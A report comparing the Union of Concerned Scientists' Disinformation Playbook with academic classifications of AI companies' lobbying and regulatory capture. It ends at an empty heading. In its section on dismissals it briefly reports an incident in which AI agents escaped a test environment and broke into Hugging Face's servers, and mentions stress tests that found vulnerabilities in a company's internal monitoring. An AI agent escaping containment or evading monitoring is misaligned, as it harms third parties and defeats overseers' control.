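# The Union of Concerned Scientists' Disinformation Playbook and AI industry lobbying

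## The Playbook's five tactics and the cases behind them

The Disinformation Playbook is a guide to five tactics that some companies use against scientific findings that threaten their business. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, launched it as a website on 24 October 2017. Its cases come from industries such as tobacco, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and professional sport. AI companies now lobby over the safety of their own products. The five tactics are one way to sort this lobbying, although writers on AI mostly use other classifications.

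Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded UCS in 1969 to scrutinise government policy involving science and technology, according to Wikipedia (2015). UCS first covered corporate interference in a long report, *Heads They Win, Tails We Lose* (2012), and later in a website that was easier to use, *The Disinformation Playbook* (2017), which it updated in May 2018. The website gives five tactics, or "plays", short names in the style of American football: the Fake, the Blitz, the Diversion, the Screen and the Fix. It opened with twenty case studies, according to *The 5 Worst Plays From Industry's Disinformation Playbook* by Genna Reed (2017), the UCS analyst responsible for the project.

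UCS sums up corporate disinformation with a line from a 1969 tobacco memo, "Doubt is our product." The memo calls doubt "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* identifies it as a document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson about using advertisements to answer anti-smoking campaigners. A company that follows this advice only has to keep its product's safety in question, because a regulator who thinks the science is unsettled has a reason to wait. The tobacco industry may not have been the first to do this. A UCS *Book Review* of David Michaels's *The Triumph of Doubt* credits the sugar industry with the original version in the early 1950s.

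Four years after the launch, the paper *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) restated the five tactics for a scholarly audience, giving each a plainer name and one main case.

### Five plays, five cases

In the Fake, a company passes off counterfeit science as legitimate research. It may plant ghostwritten articles in journals, publish good results and underreport bad ones, or commission a study whose flawed method leads to the answer it wants. Reed and colleagues also include hiding unfavourable research, and their main example is of this kind. They write that Johnson & Johnson officials knew as early as 1971 that the company's talcum baby powder contained tremolite, a form of asbestos. The company chose not to issue a more sensitive testing method and fought scientists and regulators who wanted one. Over 15 years, it failed to report at least 12 independent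 tests that had found asbestos. There is also evidence that in 1972 it deleted the tremolite figure from a test result it sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Much of this came out through internal documents, which Reuters examined in *Johnson & Johnson knew for decades that asbestos lurked in its Baby Powder* (Girion, 2018). According to The Week's summary of that investigation, *Johnson & Johnson reportedly knew for decades that there was asbestos*, the company told the FDA in 1976 that nobody had detected asbestos "in any sample", and left out three tests that had. The industry adopted a voluntary asbestos specification the same year. *A Review of the Talc Industry's Influence on Federal Regulation*, by Bird, Steffen and colleagues, argues that the industry delayed and eventually blocked federal rules for cosmetic talc. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the powder in North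 America in 2020 and maintains that it is safe. More than 19,000 lawsuits were pending when Reed and colleagues wrote.

None of that involved inventing a study. Reed had illustrated the other half of the definition with Georgia-Pacific, a building products company that secretly ran its own research programme, using methods it knew were flawed, to raise doubts about the dangers of asbestos.

The Blitz is the harassment of scientists whose results or views are inconvenient. Companies have threatened researchers' funding or tenure, attacked their reputations, put gag clauses in contracts, and taken up their time with lawsuits and records requests. The 2021 article's example is glyphosate, a weedkiller Monsanto sold. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classed it as a probable carcinogen. According to Reed and colleagues, Monsanto feared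 stricter regulation around the world. It aimed open-records requests at independent scientists on the agency's panel, sought the panel's deliberative documents, and worked with members of Congress to threaten the agency's US funding.

This case is harder to judge than the talc case. Open-records requests are legal, and a company can call them scrutiny of a public body. One of the two news reports that Reed and colleagues cite here is a Reuters story about the agency asking its experts to withhold weedkiller documents. The funding threat is better evidence of a Blitz, because a budget cut punishes an agency for its conclusion without testing whether it is right.

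A company runs the Diversion when it manufactures uncertainty about science "where little or none exists", often through a trade association or a front group (an organisation that looks independent but speaks for an industry). For example, in March 2008 the Indoor Tanning Association, which represents tanning facilities and equipment suppliers, began a national advertising campaign. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, charged in 2010 that the campaign falsely denied the skin cancer risk. It also alleged that the advertisements claimed the government had approved indoor tanning, and that a National Academy of Sciences study had found the risk of too little ultraviolet light far greater than the "hypothetical" risk of cancer. The association settled without admitting a violation, and agreed that advertisements making health or safety claims had to include a cancer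 warning. In United Press International's *Indoor tanning lobby says tanning is good* (2008), its spokeswoman Sarah Longwell had blamed "special interests using junk science and scare tactics".

In its case study, *The Indoor Tanning Association Used Misleading Ad Campaigns to Distort Skin Cancer Science* (2017), UCS reports that after the settlement the commission had to write again in March 2017 about claims still on the association's website, which the association called an oversight. A second trade body, the American Suntanning Association, took credit in 2015 for getting the Centers for Disease Control to remove from its website a figure of a 75% increase in melanoma risk from sunbeds. That dispute differs in kind from the one over the 2008 advertisements, which denied the link to cancer. Scientists can honestly disagree about how large a risk is, and removing one figure does not refute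 the link.

In March 2026 the FDA abandoned a rule, first proposed in 2015, that would have barred people under 18 from using tanning beds. NPR's *FDA backs off stricter tanning bed rules with RFK Jr.'s support* (2026) leaves the industry's part in the decision unclear. Both trade groups had disputed the science in their comments on the rule, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited "scientific and technical concerns". But many of the more than 9,000 comments came from tanning workers who appealed to personal choice, and the health department said the withdrawal did not change the established science.

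The Screen is the tactic of buying credibility through alliances with universities or professional societies. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, launched the Massachusetts General Hospital Purdue Pain Program in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists relies on allegations from a 2018 lawsuit by the Massachusetts attorney general. Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, allegedly chose to start the programme after staff reviewed sales data and concluded that it would help sell more opioids in the state. Staff allegedly told the family that the programme brought Purdue name recognition among medical students and "political protection". When state legislators considered banning OxyContin, one employee warned that ending the support might "fuel the efforts of those already hostile to us".

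Those are claims in a lawsuit. The guilty pleas of 2007 are firmer evidence, because Purdue and three executives admitted deceiving doctors, patients and regulators about how addictive the drug was. A company may fund a hospital's pain programme with no bad purpose, and from outside that would look the same as the arrangement alleged in the lawsuit. A company can also use more than one play. In *Netflix's "Painkiller" Series Reminds Us*, UCS classifies Purdue's dealings with an FDA medical officer as the Fix.

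UCS uses "the Fix" to mean manipulating officials or government processes to influence policy inappropriately. Its standard example is the revolving door, through which people move between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. In 2009 tobacco and e-cigarette companies began lobbying against regulation of flavoured e-cigarettes, despite what Reed and colleagues describe as strong evidence that flavours made addiction among children more likely. A key lobbyist, Andrew Perraut, had been an analyst at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules. Perraut met several times with that office about the FDA's rule, and the White House then blocked the agency's attempt to ban flavours. Perraut later became a policy director at the e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs. When the FDA did restrict flavours, it exempted menthol and the liquids for tank-style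 devices.

Reed and colleagues attribute those exemptions to industry pressure. Their account of the White House decision relies mostly on the fact that the rule failed after a former insider met with old colleagues. That timing is suspicious, but officials meet lobbyists on nearly every major rule, and some rules fail for other reasons. To show that this was a Fix, we would want to know what the office did with the evidence on children.

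### A firewall for each play

Reed and colleagues paired each tactic with "firewalls", their term for rules that protect science from that tactic. UCS had already published a looser list of remedies in *Stopping the Disinformation Playbook* (2017), addressed to everyone from journal editors to Congress.

| 2017 name | Name in Reed and colleagues | Main firewalls they propose |
|---|---|---|
| The Fake | Faking science | Disclosure of funding in journals; registers of clinical trials; safety testing separate from industry funding |
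| The Blitz | Harassing scientists | Whistleblower protection laws; legal support from scientists' own institutions |
| The Diversion | Manufacturing uncertainty | Disclosure of trade association members; conflict-of-interest statements in comments on proposed rules; campaigns that expose front groups |
| The Screen | Buying credibility | No research contracts with strings attached; limits on some industry funding at universities |
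| The Fix | Manipulating government officials | Scientific integrity policies that agencies enforce; independent science advisers; at least five years between industry and regulatory jobs |

Some of these measures already exist. The journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* can ban authors for three years over inaccurate disclosures. In 2017 the French government fined a scientist €50,000 for testifying about the costs of air pollution without disclosing an oil company's funding. Italy taxes drug promotion and spends the money on research into how well drugs work and how safe they are.

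Several of the firewalls depend on disclosure, which is probably the weakest part of the scheme. Most journals now ask authors to declare their interests, but Reed and colleagues concede that only a small percentage have any way to enforce this. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, are even more doubtful, because a company can evade a ban on industry-funded papers by not declaring the money. They prefer the Italian approach, in which industry has to pay for research but someone else decides what to study.

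### Where UCS draws the line

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) says that most companies do not engage in disinformation, but that a small minority does, across many industries. It also accepts that companies fund much useful research. Industry-funded studies as a group are more likely to favour industry, but the funding does not prove that any particular study is biased, and UCS asks for full disclosure. Lobbying is also legitimate, and public interest groups do it too. It becomes the Fix when a company undermines the way agencies use science or exploits political connections to reach senior officials.

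The 2021 article is somewhat stricter because Reed and colleagues suggest that universities bar certain industry funding, not just ask for disclosure.

A more basic problem is that UCS, an advocacy group, picked cases in which it already believed that companies had behaved badly. It also had a political purpose. In Scientific American's *The Disinformation Playbook on Steroids, Trump Style*, Reed and a colleague, Emily Berman, used the five names to argue against the first Trump administration's appointees. None of this makes the cases false, and they are useful for showing what a Blitz looks like. But UCS did not draw a sample of companies that had received bad news about their products and count how many responded honestly, so its cases cannot be used to estimate how common a Blitz is, or how likely it is that a company which funds a university laboratory is running a Screen.

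### Two academic classifications

Academics have tried to build such lists more systematically. Legg and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject. They gathered 68 works, 17 from database searches and the rest from bibliographies, expert recommendations and automatic alerts. They coded the texts line by line, starting with six categories from an earlier study and adding new ones as needed. They identified 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics across eight industries. Every industry used at least four of the broad strategies. The tobacco industry used all 19 of the narrower ones, and the gambling industry used 10.

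Those counts partly reflect how many documents have become public. Lawsuits have forced tobacco companies to release their files, but much less is available on gambling, so Legg and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean an industry didn't use a tactic. They left out tanning for lack of data, though it is one of UCS's main cases. The review is also not fully independent of UCS, since it cites the group's 2012 report for several examples.

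It adds detail about the rules of evidence, which the Fix covers only in general terms. Tobacco companies promoted a standard under which regulators would disregard any study that did not show a relative risk above two, meaning that exposure more than doubled the chance of harm. Second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so regulators would have disregarded the evidence on it, however good the studies were, without anyone having to dispute the findings.

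In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) used fewer cases, choosing five that were well documented: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down climate change. They began with a list of tobacco's tactics and extended it case by case until it had 28. They acknowledge that this was not a systematic review. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used hyperbolic language and influenced government. Only two attacked their opponents, the closest tactic on the list to the Blitz.

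Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that those five shared tactics together are the strongest sign that an organisation is manufacturing doubt. They also caution that a single tactic proves little, since honest people exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, and that hiding results should count for more than hosting a seminar. This is sensible advice for using the UCS list too. But their claim about the five tactics is weaker than it looks, because they compared only organisations they had already identified as manufacturers of doubt. An industry with a sound case would also criticise weak studies, recruit respected experts and lobby the government. Without such industries in the comparison, we can't tell how well the five tactics distinguish manufactured doubt from a sound case.

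## How writers have classified AI lobbying, and where the Playbook appears

Searches of the web, PubMed and the preprint server arXiv found no published work that classifies the AI industry's conduct using the Playbook's five categories. Such work may still exist, for instance in a newspaper column, because the searches did not cover news archives. The researchers who have classified AI lobbying in most detail use other categories. The closest thing to an application of the Playbook is one paper that cites it once.

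UCS does not seem to have applied its own list to AI either. When the White House issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2023) called the careful approach encouraging but said that important questions remained. Two items from early 2026 are about electricity. UCS estimated that data centres' energy needs could raise carbon dioxide emissions from US power plants by 19% to 29% over ten years under current policies, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI is pushing us towards a carbon emissions climate disaster* (2026). UCS's magazine ran a piece arguing that tech companies should pay for their share of AI's electricity.

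The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) still uses the phrase "disinformation playbook" mainly for fossil fuels and other older industries. In mid-2024, the latest UCS posts filed under the phrase dealt with Chevron, tobacco, truck makers and attacks on science at the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Combating Climate Disinformation*, a post on the UCS blog, Cell (2025) uses it for climate denial. Cell also writes that Big Tech has "aided and abetted" the fossil fuel companies, but criticizes platforms for spreading and profiting from other companies' disinformation rather than for disinformation about their own products.

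Many other writers describe an AI or tech "playbook". *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) likens the data centre industry's front groups to those of tobacco and oil. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares Big Tech's funding of academics with Big Tobacco's, and *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) draws a broader parallel with tobacco. None of them appears to take categories from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). Using the word "playbook" doesn't prove that a writer drew on UCS, since the 2021 UCS article treats "tobacco playbook" as an existing expression.

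### The one citation

The citation is in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues of the evidence that US agencies receive when they consider rules on AI. Its introduction lists the 2021 article with two other works on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, then mentions scholars who argue that AI firms pursue comparable strategies. Tran and colleagues do not discuss the five tactics or use them to classify comments.

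Tran and colleagues' own results still bear on whether AI companies manipulate the evidence that regulators see. US agencies generally have to invite written comments from the public when they propose a rule. The researchers collected 40 AI-related dockets (the public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten federal agencies. Each docket had led to some government response. They began with 13,698 comments and removed attachments under two pages, mass campaigns and supplementary material, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the citations and to help sort the sources and the commenters into types.

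A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. University comments of the same length cited 2.4 times as many, and civil society comments 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate that businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. They add that industry has other channels, such as lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

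I would not lean heavily on that conclusion.

The worry about information capture is largely about volume, and a comparison at equal length removes much of that factor. The team also removed appended reports, where a company might put its technical material. A company's most useful information may be facts about its own systems, for which there is often no source to cite.

Trade associations usually speak for industry, but Tran and colleagues counted them separately from individual businesses. The associations' comments had 1.7 times as many citations as those of businesses, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave their associations to provide the legal sources. If so, the figures for businesses understate how much industry as a whole cites.

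Over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but only 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. According to the paper's discussion section, businesses cited their own research most often, but in its table self-citations make up 40% of the research works universities cited and only 16% of those businesses cited. However, 64% of the businesses' self-citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and a preprint isn't necessarily a bad study.

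Tran and colleagues did not examine why a commenter cited a source, what the cited websites contained or whether regulators took notice. They also did not check whether the research was sound, so readers cannot use their counts to identify a Fake. One of the main statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but only 26 of the 40 dockets, perhaps because the filters removed every comment in the other 14.

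### Three rival classifications

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the three main alternatives. It draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition excludes rules against the public interest that no company sought, as well as successful lobbying for rules that serve the public interest.

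They list 15 mechanisms of influence. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, rather than the older concern that big companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

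These numbers reflect which mechanisms experts thought were important, not how often companies used them. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees an early version of their table of mechanisms, which probably prompted some answers. They did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Politics has also changed since the interviews. Only four experts brought up donations and gifts in early 2024, but Jackson and Totoni report that by August 2026, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put more than $50 million into congressional races.

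Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, built a larger list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. They drew on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions of news stories, then tested the list on 100 articles. Researchers had collected 25 of these because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. None of the paper's 129 references is to UCS, although it cites David Michaels and other writers on the tobacco industry's manufacture of doubt.

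Counting press reports can show that a kind of conduct has attracted coverage in several places and which arguments tend to appear alongside it, but not how common the conduct is. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the hand-collected articles but in 3% of the Reuters stories. This gap reflects which stories were written and collected, not how much AI companies lobbied. Lobbying mostly happens in private and rarely makes headlines, while copyright court cases do. The search may also have skewed the results, because "antitrust" was among the words that could qualify a Reuters headline for inclusion.

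Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two team members read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team could easily arrive at different totals. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they did not require a harmful policy outcome before labelling something a capture mechanism, so the 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture in the 2024 sense.

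The third list is an opinion essay with no stated method. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, starts from a contradiction. AI leaders have to tell investors that their technology will transform the world, but if it will, private companies are unlikely to be the right people to guide it. Mulgan argues that they handle this with seven moves:

- **Distract:** back interesting but low-impact projects, such as university ethics centres.
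- **Amplify:** talk about existential risk, which draws attention away from present-day problems.
- **Mystify:** describe AI as something magical.
- **Feint:** call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
- **Co-opt:** get friendly people into key positions.
- **Threaten:** warn countries that they will lose investment and fall behind.
- **Block:** prevent the creation of institutions strong enough to challenge the companies.

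Some of this has outside support, since Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. But the scheme is hard to prove wrong, because a company that opposes a rule is blocking and one that supports it may be feinting. To identify a feint, we would need to compare what a company said in public about a particular bill with what it asked legislators for.

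### Matching the lists to the five plays

Neither UCS nor any of these writers seems to have compared the lists, so the comparison in the table below is original to this report. Each category appears under the play whose UCS definition fits it best, though some fits are loose.

| Play | Wei and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | Mulgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fake | Information management | Speculative studies | None |
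| The Blitz | None | Retaliation against whistleblowers and authorities | None |
| The Diversion | Public relations; media capture | Public-facing campaigns; undermining risks or harms; rallying small firms to oppose a policy | None |
| The Screen | Academic capture | Funding research and education; sponsoring events | Distract |
| The Fix | Advocacy; procedural obstruction; donations and gifts; private threats; revolving door; information overload; relationship networks | Lobbying; private meetings; political contributions; economic coercion of government; revolving door; involvement in rulemaking; officials' stakes in companies; bribery | Co-opt; threaten; block |
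| No matching play | Agenda-setting; shared group identity; status; capture of private regulators | Disregarding law; misinterpreting law; relocating work; exploiting weak jurisdictions; standard-setting by consortium; standard-setting by monopoly; coercing competitors; hype; playing victim; ethics washing; governments adopting industry framing; conflating public and private interest | Amplify; mystify; feint |

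Twelve of Birhane and colleagues' 27 mechanisms match no play in the Playbook. Eight of the other 15 match the Fix, though that number is generous because UCS does not count ordinary lobbying as a Fix. Almost none match the Blitz, which is the harassment of scientists. This could mean that AI companies seldom harass scientists, or only that people who study lobbying don't look for it.

### What has no place in the Playbook

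The most frequent argument in the articles Birhane and colleagues studied was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of them. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Both are objections to the burdens of regulation, and a company can make them while accepting every scientific finding about its product. It may also be right about a particular rule. These arguments don't fit the Playbook's Diversion tactic either, because the effect of AI rules on innovation is far from settled. Birhane and colleagues treat them as attempts to justify capture, which assumes a lot about the motives of the people making them.

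Agenda-setting doesn't require a false statement or an attack on a scientist either. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a company presents regulation as an issue for its suppliers or customers rather than itself. Some of their interviewees described proposals to place rules on businesses that deploy AI models instead of those that develop them. Leach (2026), in *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, found something similar in the US Senate. Most participants in the hearings represented the technology industry, and the stories they told about AI helped to cast other approaches to governing it as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

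Outside the category of narratives and public discourse, the most common group of mechanisms in Birhane and colleagues' data was conduct that breaks or stretches existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. One article described a company that asked users to accept the processing of their personal data or pay. The team classed this as misinterpreting the law because, in their view, it imitated compliance. UCS's tactics mostly serve to prevent or weaken a rule. A company that ignores an existing rule and expects to get away with it has less need to dispute the science behind it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this behaviour, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

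Mulgan's "amplify" is the oddest case, because it reverses the tobacco strategy. Cigarette makers played down the danger of their product, and none of the UCS plays covers a company that emphasizes it. Sincere warnings can still crowd out other subjects, but Mulgan offers little evidence that these warnings are insincere. The 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico that Mulgan blames for setting the tone included Stuart Russell, an academic, as well as company leaders.

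### Why capture became the usual framework

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues explain why they did not use a framework about attacks on science. One reason is probably that much of the uncertainty about AI's effects is real, which makes it hard to accuse a company of manufacturing it. UCS's main cases start with a finding, such as asbestos in talc or the cancer risk from sunbeds, which a company then hides or disputes. With AI, as Tran and colleagues point out, capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects, and no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus.

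The companies also do much of the science. Birhane and colleagues describe an industry that controls so much of the data, computing power, expertise and funding that critical research is difficult without its involvement. UCS treats scientists as independent of the company, but in AI the two are often hard to separate.

The political timing also matters because, when Wei and colleagues did their interviews, no rules for general-purpose AI were yet being enforced in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, and it was still undecided who would shape the first ones. Research on regulatory capture, which goes back at least to the economist George Stigler in 1971, already had terms for discussing this. It also covers officials who adopt an industry's view without any company having to mislead them.

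This breadth makes capture harder to show, because a researcher has to say what the public interest was, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Whether Johnson & Johnson withheld asbestos tests from the FDA is a much narrower question, which a researcher can answer from documents. The Playbook is probably more useful when an AI company holds a specific finding about its own product, or faces a specific researcher who has published one.

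## Tactics aimed at research and researchers: the Fake, the Blitz and the Screen

Three of UCS's plays concern research and researchers, so the Playbook ought to fit AI best there. A Fake requires a rigged, doctored or hidden study. A Blitz requires a company to punish or silence a researcher because of a finding. A Screen requires a company to exploit its relationship with a university, not just donate to it. None of the writers cited below sorts AI cases under these names, so the classification is this report's own.

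### Funding and the Screen

The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to a company's ties with universities only when the company uses those ties to influence research and spread misinformation. Researchers have measured technology companies' funding of universities several times, but they know much less about how that funding has affected research.

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, includes an early count of computer science professors with financial ties to big technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. The Abdallas searched the public CVs and websites of 267 research professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A wider measure also counted graduate funding from these companies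 and any past job at them, including internships. The percentages below exclude professors whose history the Abdallas could not establish.

| Group | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

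The 97% figure excludes members of the ethics group whose ties are unknown. If all 49 members are counted and the unknowns are treated as having no tie, the share falls to 65%, and the share with direct funding falls to 39%. Professors needed only one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020 to be included in the group.

The Abdallas included the middle row because companies might fund professors out of a general interest in AI. That interest does seem to explain the direct funding. Professors who wrote about ethics received it at the same rate as AI professors in general, so these figures are no evidence that companies singled out ethicists for grants.

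The Abdallas do not claim that the companies intended to influence academia. They point out that the tobacco industry's motives became known only when lawsuits forced it to release documents, and that nothing similar had happened to the technology companies. Google said that its academic collaborations were "not driven by policy influence in any way". A former employee of its policy and public relations department disputed this and described personally using a professor to influence policy. This account is closer to evidence of a Screen than any funding total is, because it describes how the company used the relationship, but it comes from one person. All of this evidence dates from 2020 or earlier.

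*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how funding can skew a field without corrupting any scientist. A company funds researchers whose topics or methods already suit it, then doesn't interfere with their work. The money helps them publish and win promotion, and some become editors who judge other people's work. Most of the paper's cases come from social media, though Meta and Google are also AI companies.

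Meta's influence on one study is easier to trace. The company worked with academics on research into its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election, and every experimental design needed its approval. During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms. Reviewers and editors did not know about these measures when the work was published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The measures could have affected the study's results whatever Meta's motive, which may simply have been to protect the election.

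Their statistical example is weaker. The election research found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if leaving made no difference, was 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, it rose to 0.076, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. An internal Meta study of the platform's benefits to well-being had accepted p-values below 0.1. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, and although the different cut-offs look bad, they don't prove that anyone chose them to suit the company.

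*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how common such ties are. The team examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, looking for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently funded, employed or worked with. They found a tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed an industry link anywhere in the text. Among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. After including editors' ties and estimating the share of reviewers with ties, the team concluded that only about one paper in five was independent of industry.

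This last figure is the least certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who allowed journals to name them. The 49% also counts a paper if just one of its authors has a tie, and only 21% of authors did. On the other hand, the public records the team relied on are very incomplete. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that the records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

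Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to expose harm from a platform's design. Companies might have steered scientists towards studying users rather than products, or they might have funded scientists who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

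AI companies could be using the Screen, but the funding figures cannot show it. Internal documents like those described in the Purdue lawsuit would be more convincing evidence.

### Dismissals, gag clauses and the Blitz

Birhane and colleagues list retaliation as one mechanism of capture, and several AI disputes could qualify as a Blitz. But companies also dismiss staff and go to court for ordinary reasons, so whether a dispute counts as a Blitz depends as much on the company's motive as on its actions.

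The most serious recent case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

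Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate. Korbak said that OpenAI gave a reason for the dismissal orally but not in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

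Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By their account, Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department had not acted. After accidentally opening a sensitive message, Wang told the executive within minutes. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about AI designs that are harder to monitor.

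In both accounts, the specific accusations concern how the three handled information. Neither side says OpenAI objected to a particular scientific result, though Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. This is not yet enough to call the firings a Blitz. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see the company's investigation file and know whether colleagues who shared similar material with METR kept their jobs.

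The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. On 22 October, about three weeks after news of the dismissals broke, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. So the work had not stopped entirely, although OpenAI may have agreed to this project before the dismissals. The announcement doesn't address the letter's other concern, that the remaining staff are afraid to speak. Abrupt, unexplained dismissals can have this effect even if the company had good reasons for them.

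Google's 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, fits the definition better because it was about a research paper. Gebru had co-written a critique of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru after she refused to retract published work. But the paper had not yet come out, and Google said that it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's bar for publication. Companies can have good reasons to review their employees' papers. Still, even on Google's account, the company tried to keep its name off a paper criticizing a technology it was developing, and Gebru lost her job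 in the dispute, which makes this the strongest candidate for a Blitz among the cases here.

OpenAI's former exit agreements match UCS's wording about gag orders. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the terms. The terms covered all criticism rather than specifically targeting scientific findings, but they could have discouraged a former researcher from publishing an unfavourable finding.

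OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas fit the Blitz less well. While defending a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of one of the groups, Encode, said the demand covered communications about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case in support of Musk, and that this raised questions about who was funding it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' 2021 article counts the abuse of subpoenas as harassment when the targets are scientists. These targets were campaigners, and the dispute was about their funding and lobbying, so any intimidation would have been aimed at political opponents rather than at research.

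### Weak evidence and the Fake

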